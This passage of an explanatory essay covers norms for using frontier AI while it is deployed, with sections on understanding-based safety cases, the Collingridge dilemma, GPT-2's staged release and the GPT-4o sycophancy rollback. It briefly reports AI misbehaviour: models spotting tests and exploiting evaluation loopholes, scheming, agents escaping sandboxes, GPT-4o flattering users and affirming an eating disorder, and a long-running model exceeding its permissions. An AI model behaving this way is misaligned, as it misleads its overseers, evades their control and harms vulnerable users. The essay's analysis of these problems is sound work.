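# Setting norms for the use of powerful AI while it is being deployed

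## What is a use norm, and what does it mean to release AI before it is understood?

General-purpose AI models are systems that can write text, produce software, analyse images and, when connected to other programs, carry out whole tasks on their own. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable ones, known as frontier models. Deploying a model means putting it to practical use, whether the users are the company's own staff, selected customers or the public. Developers test a model before they deploy it, but they learn only part of what it can do and how it fails, and the rules for using it mostly take shape after people have started. How much that matters depends on what kind of rule is missing, what it would mean to understand a model, and whether anyone can reverse a release.

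Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, work through a fictional case in which a company called RobotCorp makes robots that share a workspace with people in car factories and biology laboratories. Its chief executive wants an AI coding agent, which writes and submits software changes by itself, to produce robot software faster and more cheaply. The agent runs on Gemini 2.5, an older Google DeepMind model that the researchers chose because its developer had published a safety case for it. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting.

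RobotCorp's own safety case covers human-written code. Google DeepMind's covers the risk that the model schemes, or covertly works against the people who run it, but only when the model is used inside Google under Google's oversight. It also rules out only "severe" harm, which Barrett and his co-reviewers took to mean more than $1 billion, whereas RobotCorp wants losses below $10 million and a very low risk of injury. So the agent is on sale, but nobody has settled whether it may write code for a machine that moves beside a worker.

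### Use norms, safeguards and statutes

A use norm is a shared rule, written or unwritten, about what people may do with an AI system and under what conditions. For example, RobotCorp's engineers might adopt a norm that someone reads every change the agent writes before it reaches a robot. A norm exists only if people know of it and expect one another to follow it. A technical safeguard, such as a code repository set to reject unread changes, works even on an engineer who has never heard of the rule or disagrees with it. A statute doesn't depend on the engineers' agreement either, because a legislature can enact it and courts can fine people under it even if most of the industry ignores it.

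The boundaries are less clear in practice. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) draws on the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig to argue that a technology's design can regulate behaviour as a rule would, even though nobody discussed it and legislators may never examine it. Safeguards are also imperfect, so norms and laws have to cover what they miss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026), a scientific review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, finds that users can still sometimes get harmful output by rephrasing a request or splitting it into small steps.

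The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri offers an exact test of whether a rule has taken hold. Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, considers a rule *R*, a type of situation *S* and a population *P*. *R* is a social norm in *P* if a large enough part of *P* meets two conditions:

- Each person knows that *R* exists and applies to situations of type *S*.
- Each person prefers to follow *R*, provided that she believes enough others follow it and also believes enough others expect her to follow it. Some people need a further belief, that the others may punish or reward her.

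Bicchieri calls the belief about what others do an empirical expectation, and the belief about what others expect a normative one. The preference to comply depends on both. An engineer who would keep reading the agent's code after everyone else had stopped is following her own principle rather than a social norm. Under this definition, a norm can also exist while few people obey it, because enough people may be ready to comply but not believe that others are complying.

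Her theory concerns situations in which interests conflict but everyone could gain by cooperating. Suppose two robot makers each decide whether to pay engineers to read agent-written code. With the payoffs from Bicchieri's example, both earn 3 if both pay for review and 1 if neither does; if only one pays, it earns 0 and its rival earns 4. Skipping review always earns more (4 against 3, or 1 against 0), so both skip it and end up with 1. Makers that follow a norm of review rank the outcomes differently. They like mutual review best, then mutual neglect, then skipping while the other pays, and paying alone least. The norm therefore turns the conflict into a coordination problem, in which each maker does what it expects the other to do.

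Empirical expectations are weak for a new AI system. Bicchieri writes that people form them by watching others comply over a long period, and a model that went on sale last month has no such record. In the meantime, people rely on whatever familiar situation seems closest. An engineer who thinks of the agent as a junior colleague will read its code line by line, while one who thinks of it as a compiler (the tool that translates source code for the machine) will not read its output at all. Much AI use also happens where others can't see it, and Bicchieri points out that when people can hide a breach, they may endorse a norm in public and break it widely in private.

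Gillian Hadfield, who studies law and computer science at Johns Hopkins University, uses a broader notion of norms. In an interview for AI2050's *Community Perspective*, she describes them as a group's shared labelling of acts as okay or not okay, which includes everything from etiquette to law. She treats these labels as an equilibrium that shifts as the group changes. In her fieldwork among the Turkana of Kenya, whose elders settle disputes, respondents felt less obliged to help enforce a ruling if the elders had skipped the required step of announcing the meeting in every village. She was still analysing the data when she described this finding, and a herding community differs greatly from a software market, but the finding is a reason to doubt that a rule of use will bind people merely because the company selling the system has published it.

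Use norms come from several places at once. Gasser, in *Navigating AI Governance as a Normative Field*, calls the arrangement polycentric, meaning that many centres make decisions and none has the last word. The main sources are these:

- Developers write usage policies, the contract terms in which they state what a system may and may not do for a customer.
- Professions tell their members what counts as competent and honest use.
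- Custom grows out of what users see other users do and tolerate.
- Companies and governments reach agreements, including voluntary commitments that no statute obliges a company to make.
- Legislatures, regulators and courts make law.

### What there is to understand

Developers can understand a model partially, and some aspects of it better than others. They may know a lot about what it can do, less about when it fails, and very little about why it behaves as it does, and may only be able to guess what will happen when millions of people use it. Testing before release leaves gaps in all four areas.

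Capability tests sample particular tasks under particular conditions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might lead to catastrophe, distinguishes the capabilities and behaviours that matter where people will use the system ($K_{relevant}$) from those that evaluators have adequately characterised ($K_{assessed}$). Anything in the first set but not the second is released untested. This gap can widen even if the model stays the same, because a buyer who adds a tool or a permission creates a configuration that nobody evaluated. RobotCorp's team raised this objection to Google DeepMind's safety case, arguing that memory, tools and accumulated context might give the working agent a capacity for stealth that the tested model lacked.

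Developers sometimes release a model knowing that this gap exists. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies could not rule out from their tests that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies released the models with additional safeguards.

Failures are harder to map than abilities because they don't follow human intuitions about difficulty. Bengio and colleagues describe performance as jagged. On evidence from before December 2025, leading systems could answer expert-level science questions but struggled to count the objects in a picture. Passing a hard test is therefore weak evidence that a system can do an easy task. A test that shows what a system can do (its ability) also leaves open when it will do it (its propensity). Models have become more likely to tell a test from real use, and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. If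 a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, its developer learns nothing from that about how it will behave in real use.

Researchers still largely don't understand why a model does what it does, because its behaviour comes from training and wasn't written by an engineer. This gap makes the others worse. Engineers who know why a bridge stands can calculate how it will respond to a load it has never carried. Testers have no comparable theory of a model, so they can report what it did on the tasks they tried but have little basis for predicting what it will do on others.

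No laboratory can reproduce the effects of mass use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week. Tens of millions used "companion" apps, and a small share of those users showed signs of greater loneliness and less social contact. A pattern confined to a small share of users becomes visible only in a very large group over months, and an effect on hiring can be seen only in a labour market. This is the main argument for iterative deployment, in which developers release successive systems and use what they learn from each to make the next one safer.

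Developers could at least write down the uses they foresee. Risk management standards already call for a statement of intended use, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers must also consider unintended uses and foreseeable misuse. It finds that methods for anticipating misuse are immature and that most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically. Unlike the scientific gaps, this omission is one that a company could partly fix with a few weeks of staff time. Fixing it would also help in setting norms, because people can hardly agree on a rule for a use that nobody has thought of.

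### Who has to understand, and how anyone could check

Barrett and colleagues worry that knowledge inside a company is of little use if the person who approves the release lacks it. A good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system. But pressure to release quickly now leaves less time for scrutiny, and AI tools can produce a coherent document that no one has thought through. The researchers therefore propose making the decision-maker's own understanding something an auditor can inspect.

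Under their method the decision-maker has to grasp four objects:

- The safety justification is the claims, argument and evidence that the system is safe to deploy.
- The system-in-context is the system together with its surroundings. For RobotCorp that means the model with its permissions and monitoring, and also the robots that will run its code.
- The decision-in-frame covers what the decision is for and what follows if it turns out wrong.
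- Frame-selection is the reason for taking this decision and not some alternative. The researchers treat it as a gate, because a person can master the other three objects and still be answering the wrong question.

Domain experts first assemble the analysis in a document called the Understanding Basis. In it they address questions that an ordinary safety case does not, such as whether the argument agrees with outside knowledge and whether its simplifications are "true enough" for the decision. The decision-maker then writes a Personal Understanding Statement, claiming that she understands enough to decide on that basis.

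She supports the claim by showing five capabilities for each object. She can *reason* from the evidence to the main claims, *explain* the argument in her own words, and *predict* how it would change if, say, one piece of evidence weakened. She can also *challenge* it with plausible objections and say how she would *revise* it to support the decision. Where she relies on someone else's expertise, she must say so and justify her trust. In one proposed exercise, she defends the case without automated help. In another, she looks for the faults in a plausible but flawed piece of AI output.

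The most useful part of the scheme may be its register of things not understood. Each entry records how well the decision-maker understands the item and whether her decision depends on understanding it. Not knowing how an evaluation works internally can be harmless if only its result matters. If the decision does depend on something she does not understand, she must learn it, defer to someone she has good reason to trust, or decline to decide. On this view, the description "released before it is understood" is incomplete unless it specifies the decision that the understanding is needed for. The same partial knowledge of Gemini 2.5 might be enough for using it to draft internal memos but far too little for using it to write a robot's control software.

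A team of four played the roles of expert and decision-maker at RobotCorp over 12 weeks. They found objections to Google DeepMind's safety case that they could not answer, so they narrowed the proposal from general use to a coding agent for the product team and designed further controls. Their draft claim applied for only three months, and if the agent switched to a newer model, it would lose permission to merge code until the company validated it again. Even with these limits, the team finally decided only to fund more controls and evidence, not to deploy the agent. In a second trial, they sketched how the method would handle the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares warn that superhuman AI would destroy humanity. Support for that argument had to come mostly from theory and indirect evidence, because superhuman AI does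 not exist and so cannot be measured.

The team devised exercises for all four objects and all five capabilities, but no decision-maker attempted them, so the trials give no evidence that the exercises distinguish people who understand from people who have prepared well. RobotCorp's new controls existed only on paper, so the team had no evidence to weigh and no final estimate of confidence. The trials do show that the documents can be written and that writing them changed the decision, which is a real result for a 12-week exercise. It is unknown whether real executives would decide better. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge an awkward case in which a chief executive defers to a technology chief, who defers to a head of research, who defers to the safety engineers, and it is unclear what would justify the whole chain.

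### How far a release can be reversed

Incomplete understanding is easier to tolerate if the developer can undo the release, and kinds of release differ sharply on this.

| Kind of release | Who has the system | What the developer can take back | What it cannot take back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | The developer's own staff | All access, at once | Effects that have already left the company |
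| Limited release | Selected customers or testers | Access, one customer at a time | Work the customers have done with it |
| General release | Anyone who signs up | Access for everyone, at a high cost to those who depend on it | Products and habits that have grown up around it |
| Open-weight release | Anyone who downloads the model's parameters | Nothing that people have already copied | The model itself |

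Open-weight release differs clearly from the other forms of release. Bengio and colleagues credit it with large benefits for research and for users with few resources, but nobody can recall the model afterwards, its safeguards are easier to remove, and people can run it where no one monitors them. A usage policy for such a model depends almost entirely on users' willingness to follow it.

The table mainly covers taking back access, which is separate from undoing harm. When RobotCorp's team planned how to shut the agent down, they found that they could revoke its permissions quickly enough, but code it had already written might by then be running in robots on customers' premises. Harm is irreversible if withdrawing the system does not undo it, and even internal deployment can cause such harm. Barrett and colleagues cite the 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a platform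 that hosts AI models, as evidence that agents may break out of a sandbox, the sealed environment in which developers run them.

### The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes his argument that while a technology is young enough to control, people cannot know enough about its harmful social consequences to justify controlling it. By the time those consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". As *Social Control of Technological Risks* shows, both problems arise because deploying a technology, scaling it up and building it into economic life make its effects evident and also make it hard to change.

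Collingridge did not think the dilemma was hopeless, a point that *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) also stresses. Genus and Stirling complain that researchers constantly cite the dilemma but seldom engage with his remedies. Collingridge advised keeping several technical options open and choosing those whose errors people can correct later. He also wanted people to manage entrenchment, and he preferred many small units of production to a few huge ones that need specialised, capital-intensive infrastructure. Frontier AI fits that preference badly, because companies are putting hundreds of billions of dollars into data centres. His advice on correctable choices is easier to apply, and it favours internal and limited release over general release while people still know little about a system.

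Policymakers face their own version of this problem, which Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. Waiting for conclusive data leaves society exposed, but acting early can entrench a rule that doesn't work. Rules, like the technologies Collingridge described, become difficult to change over time, which is an argument for making early ones easy to amend.

The pacing problem is the gap between technology and the rules that govern it when technology changes faster. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (Marchant, 2011) describes technology as accelerating while legal oversight, if anything, slows down, with legislatures gridlocked and courts very slow. This leaves some problems under obsolete rules and others under none. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) applies the idea to AI in robots and other machines, and argues that the lag determines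 whether institutions notice particular harms before they become entrenched.

Collingridge's dilemma and the pacing problem can each occur without the other, though people often confuse them. The effects of a slow-moving technology could stay unknown until it had become indispensable, which would be Collingridge's dilemma with no pacing problem. A legislature that needs three years to pass a bill would be late even if everyone knew exactly what next month's model would do. Better foresight therefore helps with the dilemma, while faster rule-making or slower releases help with the pacing problem.

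*The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) notes that discussions of both ideas have an air of technological determinism, the belief that technology advances by its own force whatever society does. But companies choose their release dates, and governments choose how to staff their regulators. Customs, like laws, can fall behind technology. They can form without a vote or a committee, but on Bicchieri's account they depend on people having watched one another comply for a long time, and a new model may replace the old one before that happens.

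## What can be learned only by putting a system into use?

Supporters of iterative deployment argue that developers should release systems early, while the systems are still fairly weak, and learn from their use, partly because customs take time to form. The best-known statement of this view is OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025.

OpenAI says it once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do intellectual work about as well as people, to arrive in a single leap. In that case, developers would have learned little about AGI from early systems, and could have practiced only by treating weak models with more caution than they seemed to need. The company now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. On that view, each system is the best available guide to the next, and "deployment aids rather than opposes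 safety".

The argument needs four premises:

- Capability grows in small steps, so the next system resembles the current one closely enough for experience to count.
- Real use shows failures and misuses that tests before release miss.
- Society adapts to AI through contact with it, and copes better with a series of modest changes than with one large one.
- What developers learn from one system carries over to its successor.

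The evidence is strongest for the claim that use exposes failures. It is more mixed for the others.

### Small steps, measured against what?

Google DeepMind's research plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), argues for small steps. It assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities rise fairly smoothly with computing power, research effort and data. One reason for this assumption is that many teams work on separate parts of the problem, so a breakthrough in one part usually leaves the others as bottlenecks. Researchers can also predict scores on broad tests reasonably well. In one study, they predicted average performance on 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the predicted model's computing power. But in another, predictions across a tenfold increase in computing power missed by up to 20 points.

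Individual abilities improve less regularly. The DeepMind researchers found a few cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90% correct in one step, including GPT-3 on a set of mathematical word problems. In their view, surprises are tolerable if they fall short of a jump from useless to reliable, affect only narrow skills, and are rare enough for staff to handle.

The researchers claim that progress is continuous relative to inputs, not time. If AI systems took over much of the research, inputs could grow quickly, and capabilities could rise sharply within months while staying on trend. They hope that AI would then speed up safety work too. But the engineers, teachers and doctors who have to work out norms of use would still learn at a human pace. So the best-supported version of the small-steps premise doesn't guarantee the gradual exposure that social adaptation needs.

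Even growth that is smooth in calendar time can outrun safeguards. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines a gap between the capability of AI and people's capacity to control it:

$$G(t) = C_{AI}(t) - C_{control}(t)$$

If AI capability grows faster than the ability to control it ($dC_{AI}/dt > dC_{control}/dt$), the gap between them widens even when both grow smoothly, so the absence of sudden jumps does not guarantee safety. Nor does a widening gap mean that disaster will follow, since the gap may still be small and AI-assisted research could improve control too.

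Some critics also doubt that the steps have been small. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) lists GPT-3, GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1 among the releases that felt to him like breaks with the past. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them minor, and that he wasn't convinced OpenAI's releases would meet those conditions. Both sides could be right, because an average score can rise gradually while a new kind of use suddenly becomes practical.

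### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI had tried releasing a model in steps six years before its statement. On 14 February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that could write a page or more of fairly coherent text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses the company feared: misleading news, impersonation, faked or abusive social media posts, and automated spam and phishing. OpenAI therefore published only the smallest version. It called the decision an experiment and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the full model.

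Many academics thought the fears were overblown, and some suspected a publicity stunt. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the company, arguing that AI research could continue sustainably only if researchers considered how people would misuse released models.

In May, OpenAI began calling its procedure staged release. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that OpenAI would publish successively larger versions and use the time between releases to analyse risks and benefits.

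| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published or shared with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs for research on detection; larger versions for selected partners only |
| August | 774 million | A report on publication norms and a model agreement for sharing systems |
| November | 1.5 billion | The full model and a tool for detecting its text |

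(OpenAI first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

Before the May release, OpenAI staff considered how easily people could get coherent text from GPT-2, how soon others might replicate it, what uses they could observe and what experts could infer about the uses they couldn't. Outside partners studied how persuasive the text was and how people might misuse it. In a Cornell study that OpenAI reported in August, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real *New York Times* articles, though a person had chosen which GPT-2 samples to show. In later Cornell research, the May model scored 6.07 out of 10 for credibility, the August model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI became more willing to publish the full model because it scored only slightly higher than the August one.

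Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of text from the full model, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. By November, OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but it had no strong evidence of misuse.

This history supports releasing in stages better than it supports learning from use. The Cornell surveys, the Middlebury study and the detection research didn't need a public release, and OpenAI's partners had access to versions that the public lacked. Public use mainly contributed a weak negative finding, because OpenAI couldn't monitor a model that people had downloaded. The partners needed time, and *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) estimates that substantial research on social effects takes weeks, months or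 sometimes years. Stability AI planned a staged release of its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, but the model leaked 12 days after the first stage began.

GPT-2 also helped a norm form among developers. Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington took approaches similar to OpenAI's. The start-up AI21 Labs published only a 345-million-parameter version of its own text generator, citing the size of the models already public. In Bicchieri's terms, developers had begun to see one another comply. But the norm was fragile. By August, more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, and by November other developers had released larger models. OpenAI kept to its plan anyway, to give later developers a complete test case.

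### Brundage's objection

In a 2025 statement, OpenAI attributed its caution over GPT-2 to the old belief that AGI would arrive in a sudden leap. Miles Brundage, the company's former head of policy research, had been closely involved in the release and rejected this account. According to Nolan, he said the release was fully consistent with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it, because OpenAI had published the model in increments and shared lessons at each one. He also said that none of the caution rested on that belief.

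The 2019 documents support Brundage's account. OpenAI gave its reasons as misuse, the likelihood of replication and the need for publication norms, and did not mention a leap to AGI in the announcement. Brundage was defending his own work, as first author of the May update that defined staged release, but anyone can check the record. OpenAI also appears to have revised the passage. Mowshowitz quotes a version in which the caution was "disproportionate" to the models' apparent power and OpenAI "didn't release" GPT-2. The page now has "outsized" and "initially didn't release".

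Brundage worried more about the burden of proof. He thought the passage implied that concerns are alarmist unless someone has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and that without such evidence a company should keep shipping. He called this "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems", though he had praised most of the statement and did not object to iterative deployment itself. GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, but nobody knew that in February 2019, so the outcome doesn't show that waiting was a mistake. Mowshowitz adds that a gradual release is meant to test the guess that a model is harmless while the developer can still turn it off.

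The statement is less one-sided than this criticism suggests. OpenAI writes that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise, and that it seeks to start mitigations even when a risk isn't yet causing harm. But it doesn't say how much evidence of danger should be enough to delay a release. For hard trade-offs, it refers readers to its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework.

### What GPT-3's users did

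OpenAI released GPT-3 differently, letting outside developers use it only through an API from June 2020. An API is a connection to a model that runs on the company's own computers, so OpenAI could watch for misuse and cut off offenders. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (OpenAI, 2022), by Brundage and seven colleagues, compares what the company had feared with what it saw.

OpenAI had designed its rules and detection mainly for political disinformation and, with its coding model Codex, for malicious software. It went on to stop hundreds of actors attempting a much wider range of misuse, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI had also capped the length of GPT-3's output because earlier influence operations had relied on people writing long misleading texts. A pilot study then showed that the caps had little effect on violations,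 and staff came to suspect that short posts amplifying misleading content were the greater risk. OpenAI took longer to respond to kinds of misuse for which it had no clear policy.

This is good evidence that developers are bad at predicting misuse. It is weaker evidence about how much disinformation GPT-3 produced, because a competent influence operation tries to look like ordinary use, while medical spam is conspicuous. Brundage and his colleagues asked what kinds of incident they might still be failing to detect. The question matters for later policy because *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. But in 2019 OpenAI had expected misuse to become more likely as text generators grew more reliable and coherent, so a reassuring record with GPT-2 or GPT-3 is a poor guide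 to their successors.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025. Users soon noticed that ChatGPT was flattering them. VentureBeat (2025) described uncritical praise for virtually any idea and support for delusions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* gives an example, credited to Bloomberg, in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them. By Sunday OpenAI's staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

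OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update came to be released. The automated test results generally looked good. Users also seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, in which a small number of users try it and staff compare their reactions with those of other users. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. No deployment test measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and launched the update.

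Public use exposed the model's sycophancy within a weekend. The small-scale trial had been misleading because it measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. But expert testers had sensed a problem before the public release. As former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler pointed out to Fortune (2025), OpenAI also had a written rule against sycophancy in its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. A test of that rule might have caught the problem earlier, so the episode is only partly an example of what can't be learned before release.

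Feedback from use had also helped to cause the problem. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) describes the general danger. When data from deployed models shapes the next model, users' choices act as a hidden reward that developers can't easily inspect and that may work against safety training.

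OpenAI promised several changes to its release process:

- Problems of behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, can block a launch even if the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B results look good.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the deployment process.
- Some updates go first to volunteers in an "alpha" phase.
- The company announces small updates too, with their known limitations.

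Willison (2025), who had found the company's first explanation thin, compared the longer one to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

### Contact changes the users too

The speed of the complaints suggests that people knew ChatGPT well enough to notice when it changed, as the social adaptation premise predicts. But familiarity had also made them more dependent on it. OpenAI observed that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus of its safety work. With 500 million weekly users, a fault in how the model spoke to people had become a possible risk to mental health. Restoring the old version couldn't undo any decisions people had already made on the new one's advice.

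Release also affects how much time society has to adapt. Mowshowitz thinks ChatGPT's main effect was to set off a surge of interest in AI and spending on it. If he is right, a release meant to give people time to adapt also shortened that time. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangers from AI, told Nolan that the whole approach was "reckless experimenting on the public". He warned that gradual rollouts may expose people to harmful capabilities before developers have fully dealt with them.

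### A long-running model inside OpenAI

Developers can avoid some of that exposure by having their own staff use a system first. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work on difficult problems for very long periods without human help. During limited, monitored internal use, the model went beyond what it was permitted to do in ways that existing tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access.

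Staff turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to retain its instructions through long sessions. They also built a monitor that reviews a whole session and can pause the work and alert the user. Earlier controls had checked actions one at a time. Staff then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. The company restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

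*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety methods for AI agents, recommends much the same routine, in which developers add each incident to a permanent set of tests, hold back updates that fail them, and widen a release in stages with automatic rollback. This slows improvement, so the survey suggests strict release checks for agents with high-impact tools and looser ones for assistants that can only read.

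Of these cases, this one best supports iterative deployment, because OpenAI kept the group of users small, watched what the model did and could stop it. But the tests OpenAI had developed over years of experience suited models that worked for shorter stretches, and they missed what a more persistent model would do. The company had warned in its 2025 statement that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive". The evidence that the repair worked comes from OpenAI alone, and tests built from known failures may not catch new kinds. The containment was also incomplete, because one result of the model's behaviour had reached outsiders before staff withdrew it.

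### How large a missed failure can be

OpenAI learned things about GPT-3, GPT-4o and the long-running model from their use that it had not learned from testing, and it was able to respond each time. This was largely because it ran GPT-3 and GPT-4o on its own computers, so it could cut off an abuser or restore an older version, and because the long-running model had few users and OpenAI was monitoring it. GPT-2 had no such safeguards once people could download it, but it was too weak to do much damage. These cases are no reason to expect that a far more capable model, with wider access and less supervision, will fail as mildly the first time it does something unforeseen.

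A long run of correctable failures is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose every release carried the same chance of an uncorrectable failure. Thirty releases without one would still be compatible, at the conventional 95% level, with a chance of almost 10% per release, because $0.905^{30} \approx 0.05$. The chance probably changes as models gain abilities, which makes the past record even less informative. A single failure is enough when the harm is irreversible, which is the core of the reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work.

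OpenAI accepts part of this point. In the 2025 statement, it acknowledges that a model's risks may one day be unacceptable even relative to its benefits. It might then test the model only in secure settings, restrict it to trusted users, or release tools and technologies the model had developed but not the model itself. Mowshowitz supports iterative deployment for now, provided that developers use it partly to learn when to stop. To do that, they have to decide before a release which findings would prevent the next one. OpenAI did this loosely in August 2019, when it said that malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model or a partner's results could change its plan to publish the full GPT-2.

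## When is it better to wait?

Lessons from using a system are valuable because people can act on them next time. When OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o, everyone who used ChatGPT afterwards benefited from what the company had learned. The argument for waiting is that some harms are irreversible, so the lesson comes too late for the people who suffered them, and a large enough harm would leave nobody to use the lesson. A developer that waits can still release later, but it may not be able to undo a release.

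Irreversibility comes in degrees. Suppose a school system tries AI tutors in ten schools and finds that pupils learn less. Those pupils can't get the year back, but the system can keep the tutors out of its other schools, so the finding keeps most of its value. Now suppose a model helps someone release a contagious pathogen. Withdrawing the model might prevent a second attack, but the pathogen could already have spread around the world. Human extinction is the extreme case, because nobody would be left to use what was learned.

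### MIRI's reply to OpenAI

*A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* makes the strongest form of this argument, in reply to OpenAI's case for releasing systems in order to learn from them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the essay, but it has a single author and doesn't necessarily represent the whole institute's view. Its central claim is that if there is a decent chance that superintelligence (AI far more intelligent than people) would cause human extinction, developers should wait until they know how to build it without that result.

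OpenAI describes safety as a science in which people learn from iterative deployment and not only from theory. MIRI replies that scientists have no duty to run an experiment that would probably kill everyone, and that they can reason from evidence they already have. For example, MIRI supports the principle that more intelligent minds have a powerful strategic advantage over less intelligent ones by citing the many species of large animals that died out in the last 50,000 years, around the time humans reached their regions.

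The essay also criticizes OpenAI's hope that powerful AI will help solve the problem of alignment, or making AI systems reliably try to do what people want. The plan works only if AI can solve this problem at a lower level of capability than it would need to cause a catastrophe, and if developers stop between those two levels. Nobody knows where either level lies or how far apart they are, if they differ at all.

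MIRI concludes that OpenAI has reversed the burden of proof. In MIRI's view, if a company says it is creating something far more intelligent than humanity, doesn't know how to control it and thinks it could cause extinction, the company should have to show that this won't happen. Brundage objects to demanding overwhelming evidence of danger before slowing down. MIRI goes further and wants evidence of safety before going ahead.

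The conditional claim is hard to reject, so most of the disagreement is about whether its condition holds. The fate of the large animals shows that a more intelligent species can wipe out others without meaning to, but it is much weaker evidence of how likely that is with a system that people design, train and test. The essay also gives no test for deciding when superintelligence has become safe to build, and without one the wait might never end. A faulty chatbot update is not an extinction risk, so MIRI's reasoning applies only once a new system could plausibly be the one that nobody can recall, and developers may not recognise that point when they reach it.

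### What waiting costs

While developers wait, people go without whatever good the system would have done. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. Everyone alive today will die eventually, and he argues that superintelligence might give them longer or better lives. From a person-affecting stance, that is, considering what is best for people who already exist, he finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. According to the abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), the best strategy would often be to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

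This conclusion depends heavily on the choice of stance. Someone who also counts future generations will think extinction far worse, and a few decades of delay will seem a small loss in comparison. In a note at the start of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom acknowledges that he set aside the perspective of minimising existential risk, and that an overall verdict would need to consider other factors too. Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom's schedule also assumes that developers can reach AGI and pause before anything goes wrong. The pause would come too late if $C_{solve}$ and $C_{cat}$ are as close as MIRI fears.

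Developers may also learn very little by waiting. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in an interview that AI's risks are real but that the only appropriate way to address them is to "ship product and learn" (quoted in Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*). If he is right, a developer that waits a year will face the same gamble then. The partner studies of GPT-2 are a counterexample, because they needed no public release. But those researchers had fairly clear questions to answer, and researchers can't know what to ask about a harm that nobody has foreseen.

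Economists have modelled this disagreement. Their results differ mainly because they make different assumptions about learning by doing, which means finding out about a technology by scaling up its use, and learning by waiting, which means keeping its use at a fixed scale while time passes and research continues.

### Adopting slowly while society learns

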